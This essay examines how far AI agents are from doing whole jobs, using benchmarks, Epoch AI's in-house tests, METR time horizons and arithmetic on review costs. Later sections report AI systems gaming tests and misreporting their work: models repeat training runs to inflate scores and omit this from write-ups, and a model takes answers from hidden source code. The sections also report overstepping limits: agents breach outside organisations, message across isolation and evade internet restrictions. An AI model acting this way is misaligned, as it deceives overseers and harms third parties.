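Official GDPval scores rose from 74 to 84.9 per cent, but OpenAI ran the tests and published the higher score when it launched the model that achieved it. In a more recent test by Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent company that uses its own version of GDPval, GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap was about 45 points on the Elo rating scale, which implies that judges would prefer Sol's work about 56 per cent of the time. Astra took an average of 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped too early.

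These ratings can't replace the official score. When Brand and Burnham reviewed the Artificial Analysis test, it used another AI model as the judge and compared models only with each other. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Claude Opus 5 had the leading score, 1,861, but we can't tell from such a rating what share of tasks the model does as well as a professional would.

Reported scores on APEX-Agents have risen sharply. The best score was 24 per cent when *APEX-Agents* (2026) appeared in January. Mercor later reported 49.6 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and, in its latest results, 82.4 per cent (plus or minus about four points) for Gemini 4 Argon.

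Some of that rise may not reflect greater ability. Mercor revised the benchmark in September, and Bennett, Datta and Vidgen (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, warn that scores may not be comparable if even the version of the agent software differs. The original 480 tasks were public, so later models may have trained on them. Mercor also licenses more than 50,000 other tasks by the same network of experts, and AI companies could train their models on those. None of this shows that the 82.4 per cent score is wrong, but the models have probably improved less than the rise from 24 per cent suggests.

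A score for single attempts also does not measure consistency. Mercor (2026) ran each task in the revised test four times. GPT-6 Astra, the most consistent model, succeeded all four times on 56.3 per cent of the tasks. In some cases, a model sorted through the messy correspondence correctly in one run but did not look for the necessary details in another.

### Too low and too high

All three tests can underestimate what the models can do. On the original Remote Labor Index, GPT-5 scored 1.7 per cent when it worked through typed commands and 0.8 per cent when it used a mouse and screen. Brand and Burnham note that the test computers ran Linux, which doesn't run standard professional programs such as Photoshop. Agents that worked through typed commands often had to make videos with a separate generator that garbled text. On APEX-Agents, the models had to manage 79 tools, many of which only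 repackaged ordinary software that the models probably already knew how to use. Brand and Burnham suspect that the models would have done better with a plain coding harness.

The same tests can make models look readier for employment than they are, because each task begins after someone has worked out what the client wants. The 2025 Remote Labor Index included "Do not ask any questions" in its standard instructions, and its designers made sure that the brief and files contained everything necessary. Real clients leave things out, change their minds and disagree with their colleagues. AA-Briefcase, another test from Artificial Analysis, is somewhat closer to office work. It has linked tasks and thousands of source files from projects lasting several weeks. GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 points higher on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, although the presentation of its work was worse.

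Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores on the three benchmarks would change professional jobs more than eliminate them. People would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking. Checking may require nearly as much skill as doing the original job. For example, a client who couldn't use 3D software would have struggled to tell that GPT-5.5's bathroom was a fake.

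## Why doing many tasks is not yet doing a job

An employer can test whether AI could replace her staff by giving it their work and judging the results by the same standard. Epoch AI tried this in 2026 with its own work, which includes research reports, charts and data tools about AI. The best models met about two-thirds of the requirements, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had handed it in.

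### Eleven tasks from one office

For the Epoch Automation Reports, researchers gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and received no help.

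Epoch scored the results against a rubric listing what it expects from a person doing the same task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, each meeting 65 per cent of the rubric items on average. A score of 100 per cent on a task would mean that Epoch could safely hand that task to an AI.

Suppose a report has to satisfy 20 requirements, and a model's draft scores 65 per cent by satisfying 13 of them. If the seven failures include a wrong total or a missing source, an editor will send the report back however good the rest is. Somebody then has to find and fix the problems without knowing how many there are.

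The score also doesn't mean that AI is 65 per cent of the way to doing the work. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models met the easier requirements. For example, the models could suggest promising directions for research, but they were worse at designing feasible experiments.

When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot study of other AI models, it set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22 per cent of the runs ended without an answer. Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, even though its own limit had caused them. This is worse than a formatting error, because the report can look finished while its main conclusion is false.

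Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but it produced a chart too crowded to communicate much. Epoch's designer, given the same task, made a clean and simple one. Most of the skill in designing such a chart is deciding what to leave out, which is hard to write a rule for.

The models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required them to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgement. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the clearly defined work.

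Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work. The 65 per cent is therefore an average over the tasks that remain difficult, not the share of Epoch's work that AI can do. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks as AI masters them, the average might hardly rise even as AI does more of the work.

The exact figure is open to doubt because eleven tasks at one organisation are a small sample and Epoch both set and applied the standards. The rule of one attempt without help is also stricter than what most employees face, since their colleagues usually comment on drafts. But newer models have also fallen short. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of another six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Two of them had the highest scores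 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks.

### One researcher's earlier attempt

The project grew out of a smaller trial in February 2026. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to get AI to do three tasks drawn mostly from his own work. He spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and estimated when AI would have an even chance of succeeding on its first try.

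| Task | Result | Even chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the interactive website for an economic model with more than forty parameters | A working site whose forecasts were often far from the real model's | Late 2027 |
| Write a newsletter article about the results of a survey | A readable article with so many small faults that Ho would rather have started again | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
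| Move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites | The main text on one site, with invented footnotes | Mid-2028 |

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the article. Its first draft had no graphs and left out some of the survey questions. It also explained, apparently without evidence, why forecasters had underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test. Ho gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues would do for him, and his forecast for this task allows for the same help. The comments solved some problems, but new ones appeared.

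Moving the finished article takes Ho about two hours of tedious work and very little thought, yet the agents were worst at this task. One agent couldn't copy the whole text, so it scrolled down the page and read it screenshot by screenshot. Another got as far as the footnotes, and at one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho was watching and the article wasn't sent, but an agent saves no time if a person has to watch it for two hours.

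Ho's trial and the October test used different tasks and marking, so we can't calculate a rate of progress from them. The charts do suggest some progress, since Opus 4.5 struggled even to put text in the right part of a graph.

Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks. For example, Epoch's staff prepare questions for its podcast in advance. If AI learned to write better questions than they do, the hard part would become understanding the answers and asking good follow-up questions during the recording. He thinks people who reduce a job to a known list of tasks will predict its automation too early, because it is often impossible to know the next obstacle before reaching it.

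That argument stops working if AI also learns to do each new task that people move on to, because eventually no tasks will be left for them. Ho accepts this and expects AI to replace him some years after it can do the three tasks.

### What the job adds

Suppose a company asks an assistant to prepare the monthly sales report. She knows the director always wants a comparison with the same month last year, although this wasn't in the request. She notices that the Leeds branch is listed with no sales, which is very unlikely, and finds out that its manager sent the wrong file. She calls him, gets the right one, and suggests that the branches stop sending files by email. All of this would probably appear on a list of her tasks as just "prepare monthly sales report".

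Official job descriptions are often even vaguer. O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs, lists 15 tasks for computer scientists. The first is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) points out that this covers almost everything a computer engineer does, and proposes a list of more than sixty tasks for AI research alone. A more detailed list makes it easier to see what a benchmark covers. But somebody still has to decide which of these tasks is worth doing this week, and in most tests of AI, a person makes that decision before the test begins. Ho, for instance, gave Claude the idea for the article.

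The assistant also needs to know things that are not in the request. Epoch gave its models the background information a new employee would get, which is fair for a first day. But an employee who stays for a year will know much more about what her colleagues like. Ho attributes part of the article's weakness to Claude not knowing enough about his preferences. He expects this to improve, partly because he thinks future systems will be better at learning on the job.

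Working out what somebody wants is hard even with the right information. In November, the AI commentator thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty telling what the user wanted. This is one person's impression, though he says that most of the feedback he has seen is negative too. Ethan Mollick, who writes a newsletter about using AI, had a better experience with a rival model, which he describes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He gave Fable 5.2 an extremely vague request, to create "the most impressive thing" he could share with his readers. It made a video in one attempt, and he thought the result showed creativity and judgement. However, that request left the model free to choose something it does well, whereas the director who wants last year's figures in the report has a particular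 thing in mind, even though she hasn't said so.

Models are also inconsistent at noticing when something is wrong. Astra missed the problem with its pilot study, but an agent in one of the research experiments described below got a result that seemed to overturn its main finding, checked the statistics and found an error. An employer needs to know how often models catch such problems, and a few examples aren't enough to estimate that.

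There is much less evidence about how AI systems deal with colleagues. Epoch's models worked alone, so the test couldn't show whether they would have called the branch manager in Leeds. Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, but his definition covers only intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. He says it leaves out interacting with other people. It also leaves out most actual jobs, he says, because using a computer is only one part of them.

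### The arithmetic of handing work over

Even if AI can't do a whole job, it may do the tasks that take up most of the job's hours. How much this helps depends on the work that remains, including the new work of checking what the AI did.

An employee who works 40 hours a week might hand 80 per cent of her work, or 32 hours, to an AI. If the AI's work needs no attention, she can finish what used to take a week in the remaining eight hours, which makes her five times as productive. But if she has to review the AI's work, and reviewing takes a quarter as long as doing it herself, she needs another eight hours. The same work then takes 16 hours, and she is only 2.5 times as productive.

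Some of the AI's work may also be so poor that she has to redo it. Let *f* be the share of her hours that she hands over. Let *r* be the time she spends on review and *d* the time she spends on redoing rejected work, both as fractions of the hours handed over. Then:

**productivity = 1 / ((1 − f) + f × (r + d))**

| Handed over (*f*) | Review (*r*) | Redone (*d*) | Hours for the old week's work | Productivity |
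|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | None | None | 8 | 5 times |
| 80% | 25% | None | 16 | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 25% | None | 13 | 3.1 times |
| 80% | 12.5% | None | 12 | 3.3 times |
| 80% | 25% | 25% | 24 | 1.7 times |

Halving the review time helps her slightly more than handing another 10 per cent of her hours to AI. If review always takes a quarter of the time she would need to do the work herself, she can never become more than four times as productive, even if AI does everything else.

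She could also lose time. The Center for AI Safety found that Claude Fable 5's freelance work was acceptable in 15.8 per cent of projects. If she accepted the same share of the AI's work and redid the rest from scratch, her old week's work would take about 43 hours. In practice she would soon stop giving AI the tasks it does badly, and would reuse parts of rejected drafts. But Ho faced roughly the first situation when he decided he would be better off rewriting his article.

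The formula suggests why scores can rise for a long time without much effect on a business. A report that meets 80 per cent of the requirements may take nearly as long to check and repair as one that meets 65 per cent. Hong and colleagues expect a larger economic effect as AI reaches the full human standard on more tasks, because people will then hand those tasks over. However, even good work needs review unless the employer knows it is good, and if she has recently received something like Astra's pilot study, she will want to look at the underlying data.

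In computer engineering, a similar calculation called Amdahl's law shows how the part of a process you don't speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* applies this to AI progress, and argues that if many hard bottlenecks remain, even a hundredfold speed-up of the parts that suit AI would make overall progress only a little faster.

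The overall speed-up depends on how much of the time those parts take up. If they take up a fifth of it, making them a hundred times as fast makes the whole process about 1.25 times as fast. If they take up half, the process becomes about twice as fast, and at four-fifths, nearly five times as fast. Progressing five times as fast would change a field greatly, so the law alone doesn't show that the effect will be small. People who agree about the arithmetic can still disagree about how much of research AI can do.

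The share handed over is probably highest in software. Clark (2026) wrote in *Automating AI Research* in May that the vast majority of people he meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now code entirely through AI. They also increasingly use it to write tests and check code, which would reduce *r* as well as raise *f*. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such systems, and the people he meets are not typical programmers. Even for them, writing code is only part of the job, which also includes deciding what to build and finding out whether it is useful.

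### AI research as a test case

Leading AI companies say they are building automated AI researchers. Automating this job would be unusually important, since the systems could then help build better ones. The job is also a good test of the difference between tasks and jobs, because so much of the work is programming.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that makes predictions from tables could detect that its data had changed. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to write its own paper, with $3,000 for model usage, a separate budget for graphics chips, and full internet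 access. The original researchers then graded the agents' papers as they would for a conference.

One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents could do the technical work, so that wasn't the reason. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in their harness, which the researchers had to fix. Before the experiment, nine of 11 collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

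The agents' judgement was much worse. The agent in the persona study planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both agents started with their most ambitious ideas, tested them on small or artificial datasets, and dropped them when the results were weak. They then wrote papers about what hadn't worked. One of the original researchers, Viet Nguyen, complained that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no such signal could work.

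The agents also made poor use of good advice. They could get reviews from another AI agent, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts later did. But it listed serious objections alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both about equal weight. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A doctoral student whose supervisor had rejected ten drafts in a row would probably have questioned the whole approach. The agents stopped with more than half their model budgets unspent, although they could see how much was left.

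Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written them, and might have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. But the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness and saw nearly all the same failures. The original researchers found a few of the agents' minor results interesting, and noticed that the agents' first ideas were similar to their own. So the agents often chose a sensible starting point, but failed to judge when to continue, when to give up, or what would count as an answer.

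*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test with a more definite goal. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared their results with those of a technique that human researchers had published too recently for either model to know about.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement, or 35 per cent if we generously ignore how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying existing methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs so that one run would score better by luck. The records of their reasoning show they knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 barely mentioned the extra runs in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

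Kirgis and colleagues, in contrast, found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and the agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. The studies used different models, but the agents' goals may also matter, since Epoch's test had a score that luck could improve and a research paper has no such score. For an employer, the dishonest write-ups are probably the more expensive problem. Epoch's researchers had to check every result, and *r* represents the cost of that checking.

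Owen and Bye's findings also suggest that AI falls short in engineering as well as judgement. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper during training, but they still couldn't match its results. Even when they had the right idea, they had trouble carrying it out.

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task with little or no human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. A company could therefore truthfully say that AI leads most of its research, even if its researchers still spend all day checking that research.

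### Work that no employee could match

Comparing AI with one employee also understates its abilities in some ways. Anthropic says one of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design a prototype operating system. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, the model started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The operating system starts up on a laptop and has windows, file storage, a login screen and drivers for the keyboard and network.

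No single programmer could do that in eight days. If Anthropic's account is right, an employer who wants this kind of software has no reason to care whether Fable 5.2 would make a good colleague. But the account comes from the company that sells the model, and it omits how much time the engineer spent on instructions and checking. The project also suited AI. It is easy to check whether an operating system starts, and the work began in an empty folder, with no old software that thousands of customers already depended on. The same article reports that the best model on a benchmark of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored only 53.9 per cent, and Fable 5.2 scored slightly lower.

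Employers can also change the work to suit the AI. The assistant's company could require every branch to enter its sales in one system that rejects empty files. The monthly report would then need much less judgement, and AI could probably do nearly all of it. Some companies have already changed their structure, at least on paper, by putting AI agents on their organisation charts, according to a New York Times article cited in the newsletter Confluence (2026).

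A reply to a reader of Import AI, the newsletter Clark writes, contains a broader version of this argument. According to the reply, there is little evidence that AI can produce the rare insights that transform a science, but even if AI gets better only at engineering, firms that move faster and need less labour should still emerge. The reply also includes a prediction that people will respond by raising the quality of whatever AI can't yet fully do. For example, the assistant might spend the time she saves finding out why sales in Leeds are falling. This would be valuable, but it would keep her busy, so her employer might not see any saving in hours.

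By the earlier arithmetic, if ten assistants each become 2.5 times as productive and the company wants no more work than before, it needs only four of them. The other six could lose their jobs even though the AI might still be unable to do the job of any one of the ten. The AI would also fail the "drop-in remote worker" test, because the company had to rearrange its work before the AI was much use. This matters for AGI because job losses alone would not show that a system could do what an employee does.

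## Reliability on long tasks and keeping to instructions

An employer who leaves an assistant alone with a week's work needs her to get nearly all of it right and to do only what she has permission to do. Tests of AI systems have focused instead on how much work the systems can complete at all.

The usual measure of reliability on long tasks is the time horizon, the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate. The best-known figures come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. By November 2026 the leading models reportedly had a 50 per cent time horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks. Nobody has measured their 99 per cent time horizon, but it may be only a few minutes.

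### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal, and a program can check whether the agent reached it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes a collection in which the shortest tasks take a person one second and the longest take 16 hours. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

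METR first works out how long each task takes people. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR hires professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. If one programmer takes two hours and another takes eight, the task counts as four hours long, because the square root of 2 × 8 is 4. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses estimates.

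It then runs the agent six times on each task. (Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives about eight runs for the earlier version of the test.) Once reviewers have checked the suspicious attempts for cheating, METR fits a curve to the results:

**P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)**

- **P** is the chance that the agent completes a task.
- **t** is the time the task takes a person.
- **h** is the agent's 50 per cent time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 1 / (1 + 1), or a half.
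- **β** (beta) sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

With a 50 per cent horizon of four hours and a β of 1, an agent would complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of four-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 16-hour tasks. With a β of 2, the figures would be 94, 50 and 6 per cent. Two agents with the same horizon can therefore differ a great deal in how far an employer could trust them with an hour's work.

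A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Four hours of small jobs don't count as a four-hour task, since METR regards a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem and the agent has to remember what it already tried.

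### From half a minute to a working week

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Most of the figures below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The Claude Opus 4.5 figure is from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the GPT-6 Astra figure is from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which cites the news site The Information.

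| Model | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the first model behind ChatGPT | About 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early 2026) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | About a working week, on a newer set of tasks |

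Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months for recent models. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with just over threefold at the original rate.

METR could not have measured a working week with the old tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, it needs both shorter and longer tasks, including many that the model fails. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In a March essay, *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher counted 19 software tasks of more than eight hours and found that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once, and four of those reliably. The model failed too few tasks for METR to determine an upper limit precisely, and the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, warned people to take the description "extremely noisy" literally.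 In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, introduced a harder test. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the new tasks include some that would take people far longer and some with no single right answer. The models did much worse on the open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The working-week figure for Astra therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers, and it is best treated as a rough estimate because it comes second-hand and without a margin of error.

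### What the curve implies about reliability

METR also publishes 80 per cent horizons, which are much shorter. For Claude Mythos Preview the figure was 3 hours 6 minutes. Together with the 16 hours at 50 per cent, that is enough to work out β:

- At 80 per cent success, 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β) = 0.8, so (t/h)^β = 0.25.
- The ratio t/h is 3.1 hours / 16 hours, or about 0.194.
- β = ln 0.25 / ln 0.194, which is about 0.84.

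For 99 per cent success, (t/h)^β has to be about 0.0101. With a β of 0.84, *t* comes to about 4 minutes.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model. An agent, he suggested, might have a constant chance of failing in each hour's worth of human work, as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. The 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours would have about a 4 per cent chance of failing per hour, and would complete half of all 16-hour tasks and a quarter of 32-hour tasks.

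| Chance of success | Longest task on METR's curve (β = 0.84) | Longest task with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 6 minutes | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 11 minutes | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 95% | 29 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 14 minutes |

These numbers are only an illustration. The 16 hours is a lower bound, and everything below the 80 per cent row is extrapolation. The 99 per cent figure is especially fragile. If Mythos Preview's true 50 per cent horizon were 30 hours and its 80 per cent horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter and the 99 per cent horizon would fall to about one minute, despite the better result at 50 per cent. The same calculation for Claude Opus 4.5, with 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent and 27 minutes at 80 per cent, gives an implausible 99 per cent horizon of about seven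 seconds.

METR doesn't publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Since the 50 and 80 per cent horizons have grown at similar rates, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend.

The 80 per cent figures count against the simplest version of Ord's model, which predicts about 93 minutes for Opus 4.5, more than three times what METR found. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. When METR looked at a GPT-5 agent's results on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Each kind of task could have its own constant failure rate, and the average success rate across all of them would still fall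 faster at first and more slowly later than it would with a single half-life.

### The same agents on real work

METR says its two-hour tasks are best understood as work that a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. In the Remote Labor Index, which uses freelance projects, a project's length did not predict failure.

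OpenAI has since published figures for its own research. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated how often its agents completed real assignments without help:

| Time the work would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a METR-style curve through the middle of each range gives a 50 per cent horizon of roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, still far short of a working week.

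In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam focuses on the time horizon at 80 per cent success. He puts it at about nine minutes for real work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure allows for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Estimates that extend METR's chart to the newest models are 41 times higher than the Google figure and 33 times higher than the OpenAI one. Part of the gap was expected, since specialists can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, but Naam is right that this can't explain all of it.

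His other claim, that real-world ability is growing far more slowly than the forecasts, is less secure. By the rough calculation above, OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes between March and October, which supports him, but the 50 per cent horizon more than doubled in the same seven months. Both 80 per cent figures are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in the table. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of assignments to monitor a training run, but on only 25 per cent of those to write software for running models. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач (2026)* reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed the mix of work they delegated as the agents improved. If they delegated harder work, the figures understate the progress.

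### How reliable does an employee have to be?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a chart based on 50 per cent success does not address reliable performance "at all". This is a fair complaint about how people read the chart, but whether 50 per cent is a low bar depends on the consequences of failure.

If handing a task to an AI saves £30 of an employee's time and nobody checks the result, the employer gains on average only if the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of a failure is less than £30, ignoring the price of the AI. The break-even cost of a failure is therefore £150 at 80 per cent success and £3,000 at 99 per cent. An agent that finds a bug in half its searches might be well worth having, since a fruitless search does little harm. An agent that pays suppliers needs a far higher success rate than any METR has tried to measure.

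METR's tasks are a poor guide to the consequences of mistakes. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR itself acknowledges that very few of them penalize errors. An agent can usually break something, notice, and start again, but in an office the first version may already have gone to the client.

People fail too, but METR's chart doesn't show how often, because it measures a task's length by averaging only the successful human attempts. A fairer chart would plot the success rate of METR's professionals beside the model's, on the same tasks and with the same time limit. Without that, readers can easily compare a model's 80 per cent with an assumed human success rate of 100 per cent.

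Employers accept that people make mistakes. They ask for a second signature on large payments, and they learn that one assistant is careless with dates and another with names. With current agents, the difficulty of predicting which tasks will go wrong may be a bigger problem than the average failure rate. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, a May newsletter article from Faster, Please!, claims that a new record for autonomy won't by itself persuade companies to hand over control, and this unpredictability would help explain why.

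### Trying again and checking

An agent is cheap enough to run several times. If each attempt has an independent 50 per cent chance of succeeding, at least one of three will succeed 87.5 per cent of the time.

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the benefit is usually smaller. If an agent always completes a third of a set of tasks, never completes another third, and has an even chance on the rest, one attempt at each task succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Three attempts raise that to 62.5 per cent, and further attempts can't raise it above 67 per cent, because the agent never completes a third of the tasks.

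Somebody also has to identify which attempt succeeded. In programming, automatic tests can often do this, but in other fields checking can be most of the work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly complete assignments can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

Even an imperfect reviewer helps. If an agent gets 80 of 100 reports right, and a reviewer catches 18 of the 20 bad ones without rejecting any good ones, only 2 of the 82 reports that go out are wrong. But the reviewer can't be another agent that misses the same errors, which was the problem with the AI judge on the Remote Labor Index. The check also has to come before any step that can't be undone, such as making a payment.

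### When the agent beats the test

Checking is even harder if the agent tries to manipulate the check instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on its usual harness (METR, 2026). METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. In one task, the model obtained hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

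METR calculated the 50 per cent time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five working years. The spread is wide because METR has few long tasks and the horizon depends heavily on them. Excluding the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

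The usual rule makes sense for an employer, since an agent that copies the answer from a hidden file hasn't done the work. But 11.3 hours could easily be too low as an estimate of what the model is able to do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, and METR can't tell from the attempt. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so the result may partly reflect how the test was worded.

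METR judged Sol's ability from other evidence, namely OpenAI's benchmark results and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Agents that went outside their limits

A human assistant who guesses the director's password to finish the sales report will probably lose her job, even though she finished it. Competent work includes staying within what the employer has authorised. In the schema, the success rate *r* should therefore count only attempts that stay within those limits, which is how METR's usual rule treats cheating.

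In 2026 this became a practical problem for AI developers. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It found that about 700 had joined the attack, and concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

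OpenAI moved to contain the agents and then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Its researchers' recorded safety work rose by 77 per cent between January and September, through hiring and transfers from other work. The company partly attributes the increase to the events of July.

Anthropic disclosed similar incidents at the end of July. Its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that the company had misconfigured, with the first breach in April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic stopped its external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

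Later that month, an OpenAI agent got around the limits on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Press Trust of India linked the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

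On 28 September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to the report, OpenAI held the model back because it had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests, not because it lacked ability.

### Could not, or did not

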